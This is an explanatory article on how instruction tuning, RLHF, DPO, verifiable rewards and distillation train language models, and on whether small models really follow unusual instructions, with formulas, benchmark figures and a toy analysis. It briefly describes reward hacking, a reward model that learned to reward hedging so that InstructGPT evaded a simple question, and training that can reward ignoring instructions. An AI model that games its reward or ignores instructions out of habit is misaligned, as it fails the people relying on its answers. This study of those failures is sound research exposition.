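# Instruction tuning, RLHF and whether small language models learn to follow instructions

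## What instruction tuning is meant to achieve

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of chatbots and other AI assistants. Developers first train a language model to predict text, so it continues whatever someone types. They then train it further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it carries out a request instead of extending it. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several of the model's responses and further training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. The aim is a general ability to follow instructions, including ones that are not in the training data, because developers cannot foresee every request.

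### Text prediction and the base model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word or a fragment of a rare one. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, often tens of thousands long. Given some text, the model computes a score z_v for every token v in the list and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or so rounds of this.

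The scores come from a long chain of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers are called the model's parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, and the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion. A training program repeatedly takes a stretch of real text, finds the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower −log p. A model with only this training is called a base model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia.

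Nothing in pretraining favours answering a question over continuing it. On the web, a question often comes before its answer, but it may also appear in an exam paper or a list of writing prompts, where another question is the most likely thing to follow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the instruction-tuned InstructGPT, gives examples of this from GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not hand-pick the outputs, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. So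 the base model could do the task, but it didn't reliably treat the prompt as a question to answer.

Fortune (2022) reported a similar case. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might write more phrases like the request. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained why in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

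### How a conversation reaches the model

An instruction-tuned model is still a next-token predictor. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used model library, starts from the fact that language models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have been trained for chat. In chat, that sequence is a conversation that software has formatted like a script, with special tokens marking where each message begins and ends and who it is from.

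The three main roles in the script are system, user and assistant. A system message, usually at the top, holds the developer's instructions for the whole conversation. In one example from Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a lesson in its course on training models, the system message requires a customer-service bot to always be polite and clear. User messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies. At the end of the script, the software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without the marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

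In an example from Hugging Face, the system message is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model answers that a human can't eat any, and it uses pirate dialect because of the system message. The model receives both messages as one sequence of tokens, so if one should take priority when they conflict, the model has to learn that in training.

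The markers are arbitrary. Two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. So part of tuning is simply familiarizing the model with one layout.

### The goal in its authors' words

Wei and colleagues tuned their model, FLAN, on tasks described in instructions, hoping that "the LM will learn to follow instructions and do so even for unseen tasks". They grouped their datasets by type of task and counted a dataset as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from any group it belonged to. To test a model on translation, for example, they left all translation data out of its training. This was stricter than some earlier work, which counted a task as new if the particular dataset was missing from training.

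Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". They too wanted training that would carry over to new tasks, since paying people to supervise a model on every task it might perform would cost far too much. They were encouraged that InstructGPT followed instructions about code, and some in languages other than English, although both made up a tiny part of its tuning data. They took this to suggest that their models could "generalize the notion" of following instructions. The evidence is only suggestive, because they did not count how often this happened, and they noticed that the model often replied in English to an instruction in another language.

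The FLAN and InstructGPT teams had slightly different goals. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, distinguish generalisation to new tasks, which the FLAN team tested, from generalisation to new instructions of the kind users write, which the InstructGPT team aimed for. A model could handle a new wording of a familiar task but might still fail at an unfamiliar one.

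OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes tuning as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. If that is right, what a tuned model can do depends heavily on what its base model could already do, which leaves open how much tuning can add to a small model.

### Three things that go by one name

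People use "follows instructions" to mean at least three different things, and a model can have one without the others.

The least demanding aim is answering in the expected form. The output reads as a reply, stops when it is finished, and contains one of the permitted labels if the prompt asks for a label. This alone can raise a test score considerably. Kung and Peng tuned a model of 770 million parameters on a large collection of tasks with instructions, then tested it on new classification tasks. With one training example per task, the share of its outputs that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, and its accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. A program that picks a permitted label at random scored 42.6%. The similar scores don't prove that the tuned model was guessing, and with 200 examples per task it reached 52%. But with one example per task, learning the expected form could account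 for almost the whole gain.

Answer-like behaviour may not even need training. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues used three handwritten rules to adjust the output probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter base model. The rules make the end-of-text marker gradually more likely, make a few formatting and hedging tokens less likely, and penalise words already used in the response. With these rules, the base model gave recognisable answers to general requests, and a language model judge preferred them to those of an instruction-tuned version about 24% of the time, well short of parity. But the rules contain no information about any task, so whatever was useful in the answers must have come from the base model.

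In a more substantial sense, following instructions means performing a familiar task on request, such as summarising or translating a text. The instruction selects among the things the model can do. How much it affects the output is hard to tell, because the task is often clear from the rest of the input. For example, a passage followed by a question and four lettered options calls for the correct letter under almost any instruction.

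In the most demanding sense, following instructions means departing from the usual answer when the instruction requires it, and in the way it specifies. To do this, a model has to overcome its task prior, the learned tendency to perform a familiar task in the usual way regardless of the instruction.

A model can do a familiar task correctly and in the right form without following the instruction. Suppose a film review reads, "The plot is thin, but the two leads are a joy and I would gladly see it again." When the prompt asks for the sentiment in one word, positive or negative, the model correctly outputs "positive". The prompt then asks for the opposite sentiment, with the same review and the same two words allowed, and the model outputs "positive" again. This output is one of the permitted words and accurately describes the review, so it would get full credit against the dataset's answer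 key. It is wrong only because the instruction asked for the opposite sentiment.

A model that misjudges the review and outputs "negative" both times would seem to obey the second request by accident. The comparison is therefore informative only for reviews that the model classifies correctly under the ordinary request.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran this comparison on models from the Qwen3.5 family. When asked for the opposite label on one set of short informal texts, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the true label on about 96% of the items it had previously got right. The 27-billion-parameter model did so on under 3%. They compared only the scores each model gave to the two permitted words, so the result does not measure whether a model would answer in the required form.

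Hardly anyone wants the opposite of a review's sentiment, but this artificial request is useful for testing whether a model follows instructions, because the correct answer differs from the one the model would give out of habit. With most natural requests the two answers are the same, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it came from the instruction or from habit.

### Small models and the people who use them

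A small model is, by convention, a language model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper that argues for wider use of such models, defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. By its estimate, most models below 10 billion parameters met this definition as of 2025. This is plausible, since a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, which a good home graphics card can hold. GPT-3 would need 350 gigabytes at the same precision.

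Small models are attractive because they need fewer resources and can run locally. According to the same paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model involves between a tenth and a thirtieth of the delay, energy and computation of serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. A model on the user's own machine works offline, and the data need not leave the building, which matters to anyone handling, say, medical notes or legal files.

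Users of small models often need something other than the default behavior. A firm's database might record an unhappy customer as 1 and a happy one as 0, while sentiment datasets commonly do the reverse. If a small model reverts to the common convention, its output is still a valid digit, so it passes a format check and the program that receives it raises no error. The mistake is found later, if at all, and a user who chose a small model to save money may not be paying for a larger one to check its output.

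*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* contains a possible reply to this worry. Much of the work inside automated systems is narrow and repetitive, and fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on GPUs, so a developer can train in the specific behaviour and output format the job requires. That seems right for a fixed job, and it makes the ability to follow unusual instructions matter less. It doesn't help someone who downloads a general-purpose model and types a request, or a developer whose rules soon change and who hoped to update them by editing the prompt.

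### The question, and what could answer it

It is unclear whether instruction tuning teaches a small model to base its output on the instruction or mostly teaches it the form of an answer and a set of familiar tasks. The two founding papers offer some support for each view. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Wei and colleagues found that tuning made their models of 8 billion parameters and below worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up the models' capacity. Neither result separates out the cases where an instruction conflicts with what the model would do by habit.

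Benchmark scores on held-out tasks are plentiful, but Farajidizaji and Raina point out that this research mainly tests whether a model can do a new task, and seldom whether it can set a familiar one aside. Researchers have also removed or scrambled the instructions during training to see whether their wording contributed to the gains. A more direct test uses prompts that conflict with the model's habits, such as swapped labels, negated questions, requests for a deliberately different answer, odd formats, forbidden words, or a user message that contradicts the system message. When a small model fails these tests, retraining it or examining its internal activity may help show whether it lacks the ability or has it but does not use it.

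## How models are trained to follow instructions, and what that training rewards

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model to reproduce good responses to instructions. Many then have the model write its own responses and adjust it according to a measure of their quality. Every stage uses training to improve a number, whether or not that number matches what the user wanted. OpenAI trained InstructGPT using the classic sequence of SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Current recipes keep much of that sequence but replace one step or another.

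### Supervised fine-tuning

The data for SFT are pairs of a prompt, x, and a good response, y. From the model's next-token probabilities, software can work out how likely it was to write each token of y, given the prompt and the tokens of y before it. The quantity that training lowers, called the loss, is

L_SFT = − Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where π stands for the model and y_t for the token at position t of the response. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.99 adds only 0.01. Most of the training signal therefore comes from tokens that the model did not expect.

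Instruction tuning applies the pretraining loss to the response alone. The model still sees the prompt as context, but the prompt's tokens don't count toward the loss. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), for example, trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 2 billion active parameters to write analyses of individual cases. Each training example had a system prompt that set up the role of an analyst, a user message with the facts of one case, and an analysis for the model to learn. Only the analysis counted toward the loss, and everything before it was masked.

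The system prompt was identical in every example, so its wording could not help the model predict which analysis came next. The loss would be the same whether a model trained this way writes analyses only when it receives that prompt or under any prompt. This hardly matters for a model with one job, but a general assistant has to learn from examples in which the response varies with the instruction.

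Developers also choose how to combine the loss across tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later training of OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2's original SFT run summed the loss over tokens, while the rerun took the mean. Under a sum, every token counts equally, so a one-word answer has about as much influence as one word of an essay. An instruction that changes a single word of the output, such as a request for the opposite label, therefore makes up an even smaller share of the loss than it does of the examples.

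For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, after testing how well they could spot harmful output. These labellers wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version on OpenAI's website. The labellers wrote others themselves, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote prompts as instructions. The researchers told the labellers to infer what each prompt's writer wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

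Training went through these examples 16 times. The loss on held-out examples got worse after the first pass, but further passes improved people's ratings of the responses, so a lower SFT loss doesn't always mean a better assistant.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write a good one, and comparing answers is quicker than writing them. For the second stage, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The dataset contained about 33,000 prompts.

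The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, r(x, y). They built it from an SFT model by removing the last layer, the one that produces token scores, and training the rest to output one number. For a pair in which the labeller preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

L_RM = − log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

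The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the labeller prefers the first response. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of 1 gives 0.73. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if not, so training raises the score of the chosen response relative to the other. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the loss, so the researchers shifted the scores to make the labellers' own responses average zero.

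The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. To test whether the reward model had learned only particular people's tastes, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The resulting models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Most of what the models had learned carried over to new labellers, at least those hired in the same way.

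Labellers rank whole responses, so each ranking reflects accuracy, tone, length and attention to the instruction all at once. The reward model has to infer from many rankings what the labellers cared about, and sometimes it infers the wrong thing. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model had learned to score hedging highly in general.

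### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

The third stage uses prompts without responses, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The model writes a response to each, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model starts as a copy of the SFT model, and training tries to maximise

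E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ]

where E means the average over prompts and over the responses that the current model π writes to them. The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. If the current model is ten times as likely as the SFT model to write a certain response, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3β. The researchers choose β to set how strongly the penalty counts. They need it because the reward model is only a rough stand-in for the labellers, and a model that chases its score without restraint may end up with text that scores well and reads badly.

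The penalty also protects the habits that the model brought from SFT. A short calculation gives the probabilities that would maximise this objective for a fixed reward:

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user asks for an unusual answer, and the SFT model gives the usual one a probability of 0.99 and the requested one 0.01. To become the more likely answer, the requested one needs a reward that is higher by more than β log 99, or about 4.6β. If β is small, the difference in reward can be small too. But the reward model still has to score the requested answer higher, and it can only have learned to do this from comparisons in which labellers marked the difference.

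Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it by adding a third term, γ E[ log π(x) ], which rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. Raising β instead worked less well because it reduced the reward considerably, and scores on two of the reading tests never fully recovered. The version they call InstructGPT includes the pretraining term.

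### What the labellers' preference for the 1.3B model means

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 received a few worked examples before the prompt to help it follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find the best examples. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the examples 71% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

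SFT and RLHF can make a small model more useful than a base model a hundred times its size. Their effect on its ability to follow instructions is less clear. The test prompts were typical customer requests, and a base model loses on these whenever it continues the prompt instead of answering it. Labellers also recorded whether each response attempted the right task and met explicit constraints such as a length limit. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both, but the main results pool all three model sizes, so they don't show how much the smallest model improved.

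Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train every size of model, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The 1.3-billion-parameter model therefore learned from a reward model more than four times its size. It did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models are prone to answer with common falsehoods, although the larger versions improved on this test.

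A comparison in the same paper suggests that the choice of instructions in the training data matters a lot. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of the full-size GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, another collection of public datasets with instructions attached. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The researchers noted that public datasets favour tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what their customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

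### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is laborious, since the developer has to train a reward model first and then generate new responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both. It starts from the formula for π* above, which one can turn around to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself. The awkward quantity Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the difference:

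L_DPO = − log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x) ] )

The method measures how much more likely the model is than the SFT model to write the preferred response, does the same for the rejected response, and trains the model to widen the gap between the two. β again controls how much the model gains by moving away from the SFT model. The developer needs only a fixed list of pairs, which can come from other models as well as from people.

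What the model learns then depends on how the two responses in a pair differ. If both follow the instruction, or neither does, the pair doesn't directly teach the model to follow instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), AI2's report on a later model family, shows how much the contrast matters. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AI2 took the preferred responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the rejected ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. The SFT model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. More SFT on the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

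The improvement was mostly in mathematics and code. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the model's score fell from 79.7 to 75.2. This is surprising, because the model that supplied the preferred responses scores 87.4 on that test and the one that supplied the rejected responses only 62.3. The preferred responses presumably followed instructions better, but they also differed from the rejected ones in so many other ways that training mostly reinforced those differences.

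### Rewards from a program

For some requests a short program can judge the response. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, run a piece of code, or count words. The reward is then simply

r(x, y) = 1 if the response passes the check, and 0 if it fails

and reinforcement learning proceeds as before, with the program in place of the reward model. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. The Qwen team, in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), values such rules for their precision, which makes reward hacking harder, meaning high scores for responses that are not really good.

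However, the program checks only what it was written to check. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on checkable instructions alone, higher scores for meeting the constraints came with lower scores for general chat. Adding other kinds of prompts, including some where a language model judged the responses, kept the chat scores up and preserved the gain in meeting constraints.

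One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every response in the group passes, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. AI2 therefore drops prompts that the model gets right too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3.

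A model also learns nothing when all its sampled answers fail. If a small model's habit is so strong that it gives its usual answer in every sample, even though the instruction requires a different one, every sample gets zero reward and the parameters don't change. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour that the model shows occasionally, but only once that behaviour has appeared in a sample.

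### Distillation

A small model (the student) can also learn from a larger one (the teacher). In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student is trained on them with SFT. This costs very little. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, a large model wrote about 7,300 usable texts for the analysis-writing model for under $4.

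A second form uses the teacher's probabilities. Where a written response shows only the token that the teacher chose, the probabilities also show which others it considered and how seriously. The loss at one position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models:

L_KL = Σ_v p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p_T is the teacher's probability for v and p_S is the student's. The loss is zero when the two probabilities match for every token, and large when the teacher gives a token high probability and the student gives it almost none.

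Distillation can compare the teacher and the student on text written by either model. When the teacher writes the text, the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's at each token.

For unusual instructions, distillation has an advantage over a pass-or-fail reward. If the teacher follows an instruction to give the opposite label and the student doesn't, their probabilities differ at the first token of the answer, so the student gets a correction even if it would never have written the requested word. This works only if the prompt is in the training set and the teacher follows the instruction.

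### How developers train small models now

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes two training routes. The largest models went through four stages: SFT on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, more SFT to combine a reasoning mode with a quick-answer mode, and general reinforcement learning. The last stage covered more than 20 kinds of task. Its rewards came from rules, from a 72-billion-parameter model that compared responses with a reference answer, and from a reward model trained on human preferences.

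Five smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and one model of a different design had a shorter training process. They learned first from larger models' responses, and then learned to match the probabilities of the 32-billion or 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 on text they generated themselves. Human preferences therefore influenced these small models largely through the larger ones.

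The Qwen team chose distillation because it used less compute and gave better results. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, they compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. On a set of problems from a 2024 American maths competition, the starting score was 55.0. Reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6 in 17,920 GPU hours, and distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800. Distillation also slightly increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. That fits the idea that a teacher can add answers the student would not find by itself. But the comparison used only maths and code prompts, so it doesn't show whether distillation is also the better way to teach a small model to follow unusual instructions. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team credited the same approach for its later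 vision-and-language models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Google's small models rely on teachers earlier in training. Gemma 3 learned from a larger model during pretraining and again during instruction tuning, which also included several kinds of reinforcement learning, according to the summary in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar tuning for Gemma 3's successor, with an added reasoning mode. This suggests that the smallest Gemma 4, which has 2.3 billion parameters excluding some large lookup tables, also had a teacher. Its developers added training examples that encourage hedging and refusals to reduce invented facts. They report no loss on other measures, but the pumpkin case is a reason to watch for one.

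*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral makes small models from a larger one. The developers start with Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, remove parts of the network, and train what is left to match the original's token probabilities. They repeat this to get smaller and smaller models. Training only to match the teacher's probabilities worked better than combining that with the ordinary next-token loss. The developers then tune the resulting base models separately into instruction-following and reasoning versions. Because the base models partly learn by imitating a larger model, an instruction-tuned Ministral's ability to follow instructions comes from both its own tuning and the larger model's pretraining.

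AI2's models are trained most like InstructGPT. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a 32-billion-parameter version, the last stage used two sets of maths problems and a set of prompts with checkable constraints. The 1-billion-parameter model retrained in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* was trained with the same three methods, with the reinforcement learning split into two stages.

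For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which also has 7 billion parameters, AI2 added an initial stage of SFT on responses with long written reasoning. It then trained the model with SFT on ordinary instructions, followed by DPO and verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* explains that AI2 added the first stage because it improved performance on mathematics and code without making the answers longer.

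Larger models supplied a good part of the data, and SFT on their output is the simplest form of distillation, though AI2 doesn't present it that way. To teach Olmo 3 to use tools such as a search engine, Ettinger and colleagues collected about 29,000 records of agents built on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 answering questions. They also had OpenAI's models invent another 200,000 conversations with simulated tools.

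Small models today get most of their instruction training from the outputs of another model, the teacher. This may be better than learning from 40 contractors if the teacher handles unusual requests well. But it doesn't change which requests the training covers, because the teacher can only respond to those that a person or program has written.

### Why ignoring an instruction can cost little

All the losses and rewards above are averages over a collection of prompts. Two models that respond identically to those prompts get the same score, even if they would respond differently to other prompts. If nearly every instruction in the collection asks for the usual answer, a model that follows instructions and one that gives the usual answer regardless of the instruction will respond almost identically, so training will do little to favor the first.

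Training can even reward a model more for ignoring instructions than for following them imperfectly, as a toy case with invented numbers shows. A share e of the training examples require a departure from the usual answer, such as the opposite label. A policy that ignores the instruction and always gives the usual answer gets only these wrong, so it scores 1 − e. A second policy uses the instruction but makes mistakes on a share d of all examples, perhaps by treating a harmless "not" in an ordinary request as a sign to reverse the label. It scores 1 − d, so the first policy scores higher whenever d is greater than e. With e = 0.001 and d = 0.002, the scores are 0.999 and 0.998, or 10 and 20 mistakes over 10,000 examples.

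Real SFT uses log probabilities instead of counting mistakes, but the policy that ignores the instruction can still have the lower loss. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each policy always gives its chosen answer a probability equal to its overall accuracy. The average loss is then about 0.008 for the policy that ignores the instruction and 0.014 for the one that follows it.

The later stages can also fail to teach a model to follow unusual requests when e is small. At e = 0.001, a reward model that ignored these requests would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which is less than the margin of error of 0.4 points either way on the 72.4% that Ouyang and colleagues measured. In reinforcement learning, 31 of 31,000 prompts would be unusual. If the SFT model gave the requested answer to these prompts 1% of the time, a full pass with one response per prompt would more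 likely than not produce no such answers to reward.

The toy case shows only that this is possible. It chooses between two finished policies by score, whereas gradient training changes the parameters a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current examples, and can reach policies that the toy case leaves out. One such policy answers from habit until something in the instruction signals a departure from it, then follows the instruction. If it recognises the signals reliably, it scores better than both policies in the toy case.

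SFT may teach a model to follow instructions even when few examples require it, because the loss pushes harder on examples the model gets wrong. If the model gives the right answer probability p, the loss pushes that answer's score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If a model ignores instructions and always gives the usual answer a probability of 0.999, then in a thousand examples, the 999 ordinary ones each push towards the usual answer by 0.001, and the single unusual one pushes the other way by 0.999. These pushes cancel for a parameter that affects all the answers alike. But if only the unusual example's instruction contains the word "opposite", a parameter that affects the answer only when that word appears gets the large push and none of the small ones. A model can therefore learn from rare examples if it has a parameter, or a combination of them, that responds to the right feature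 of the instruction.

Pretraining may well have supplied that already. People often write about opposites, reversals and exceptions, and a model that predicts their text has to keep track of them. Today's base models are often trained on instructions too. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written reasoning in a 100-billion-token stage at the end of pretraining, to prepare the model for tuning. If a base model already understands unusual instructions, d may be small from the beginning, and tuning only has to avoid damaging the ability.

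The toy case also fits some kinds of prompt much better than others. Nearly half of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted asked for a piece of writing. In those prompts the instruction is often the whole prompt, so a model that ignored it would fail almost every time. Only 3.5% of the prompts were classification, where the input alone often shows what the task is. Training thus strongly rewards reading an instruction to find out what the task is, but it may hardly reward noticing the clause that changes the usual answer.

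Developers can also change e. AI2 drops prompts that the model already answers correctly, which raises the share of prompts it gets wrong, including any unusual ones in the pool. The Qwen team deliberately added conflicting instructions. Users of Qwen3 can turn its reasoning mode on or off with a short command in a message. In the SFT stage that combined the two modes, the team scattered contradictory commands through long conversations and trained the model to obey the latest one. This training covers only one pair of commands, and it is unclear whether it affects how the model handles other conflicting instructions.

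In the toy case, the share e is a property of the data, but d is a property of the model, and small models make more mistakes. The same training set could therefore favour following instructions in a large model and ignoring them in a small one. The gap that Farajidizaji and Raina found between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models is consistent with this, but it could also arise because small models learn less from pretraining about what such requests mean.

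The evidence from InstructGPT is mixed. Without any instruction about tone, its output was about as toxic as GPT-3's. It was less toxic when the prompt asked for respectful text and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text, so the model followed the instruction even when few people would call the result a usual answer. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few training prompts contained false premises, and that the model did not generalise well from those few. They thought that having people deliberately look for such failures and add them to the data could greatly reduce the problem. In the toy case, this means raising e.

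## Standard evaluations of small models

Researchers usually evaluate instruction tuning with benchmarks, which are sets of test items that a computer can mark. Some benchmarks use held-out tasks to measure whether tuning on one set of tasks makes a model better at others. Other benchmarks add explicit constraints to a request, such as a word limit, and check whether the response meets them. In the earliest results for small models, tuning improved performance on held-out tasks in some cases and reduced it in others.

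### An early disagreement about size

Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes, with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Each learned about 40 tasks. They then tested the models on three kinds of task left out of the tuning: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning. Tuning helped the two largest models considerably and made the other three worse. They thought the large models, unlike the small ones, might have had capacity left to learn how to follow instructions in general, but they did not test this.

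A month later, Webson, Raffel and colleagues reported the opposite in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They tuned models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on a similar mixture of public datasets and called the result T0. They tested it on 11 datasets from four kinds of task that were not in the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent on seven of these datasets. Each figure is the median over several wordings of the prompt, and the chance column gives the score for random guessing.

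| Dataset and task | Chance | Untuned, 11B | T0, 3B | T0, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| StoryCloze: choose the ending of a story | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| ANLI, round 1: a harder version of RTE's task | 33 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| Winogrande: work out what a pronoun or gap refers to | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
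| WiC: is a word used in the same sense twice? | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| HellaSwag: choose how a passage continues | 25 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |

The 3-billion-parameter T0 scored clearly higher than the untuned 11-billion-parameter model on five of the 11 datasets. On the other six it stayed close to chance, although the 11-billion-parameter T0 scored above chance on all of them. At 3 billion parameters, tuning helped on some new tasks and made no visible difference on others.

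Webson and colleagues gave two explanations for the disagreement with FLAN. One was that their prompts were more varied, since 36 people had contributed them and the organisers had encouraged creativity. In one prompt, for example, the user poses as a Quora administrator deciding whether to merge two questions. But the same paper contains evidence against this as the main reason, at least for the 11-billion-parameter model. When the researchers trained that model with just one prompt per dataset, its median score still beat the untuned model's on 10 of the 11 datasets. Extra prompts raised the scores further.

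The other explanation was the base model. T0 started from T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network processes the whole input and another generates the output. T5 was trained mostly to fill in gaps in text, then for a shorter period to predict the next token. Webson and colleagues pointed out that gap-filling has often been more effective for pretraining than next-token prediction.

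T0's base model may also have had more room to improve through tuning. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the untuned 11-billion-parameter model scored 6.2%, while a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 72.5%. Webson and colleagues suspected that part of this difference arose because GPT-3 had seen many of the test passages in training. Even so, T0's base model predicted text poorly for its size, and it is easier for tuning to raise a score that starts near chance.

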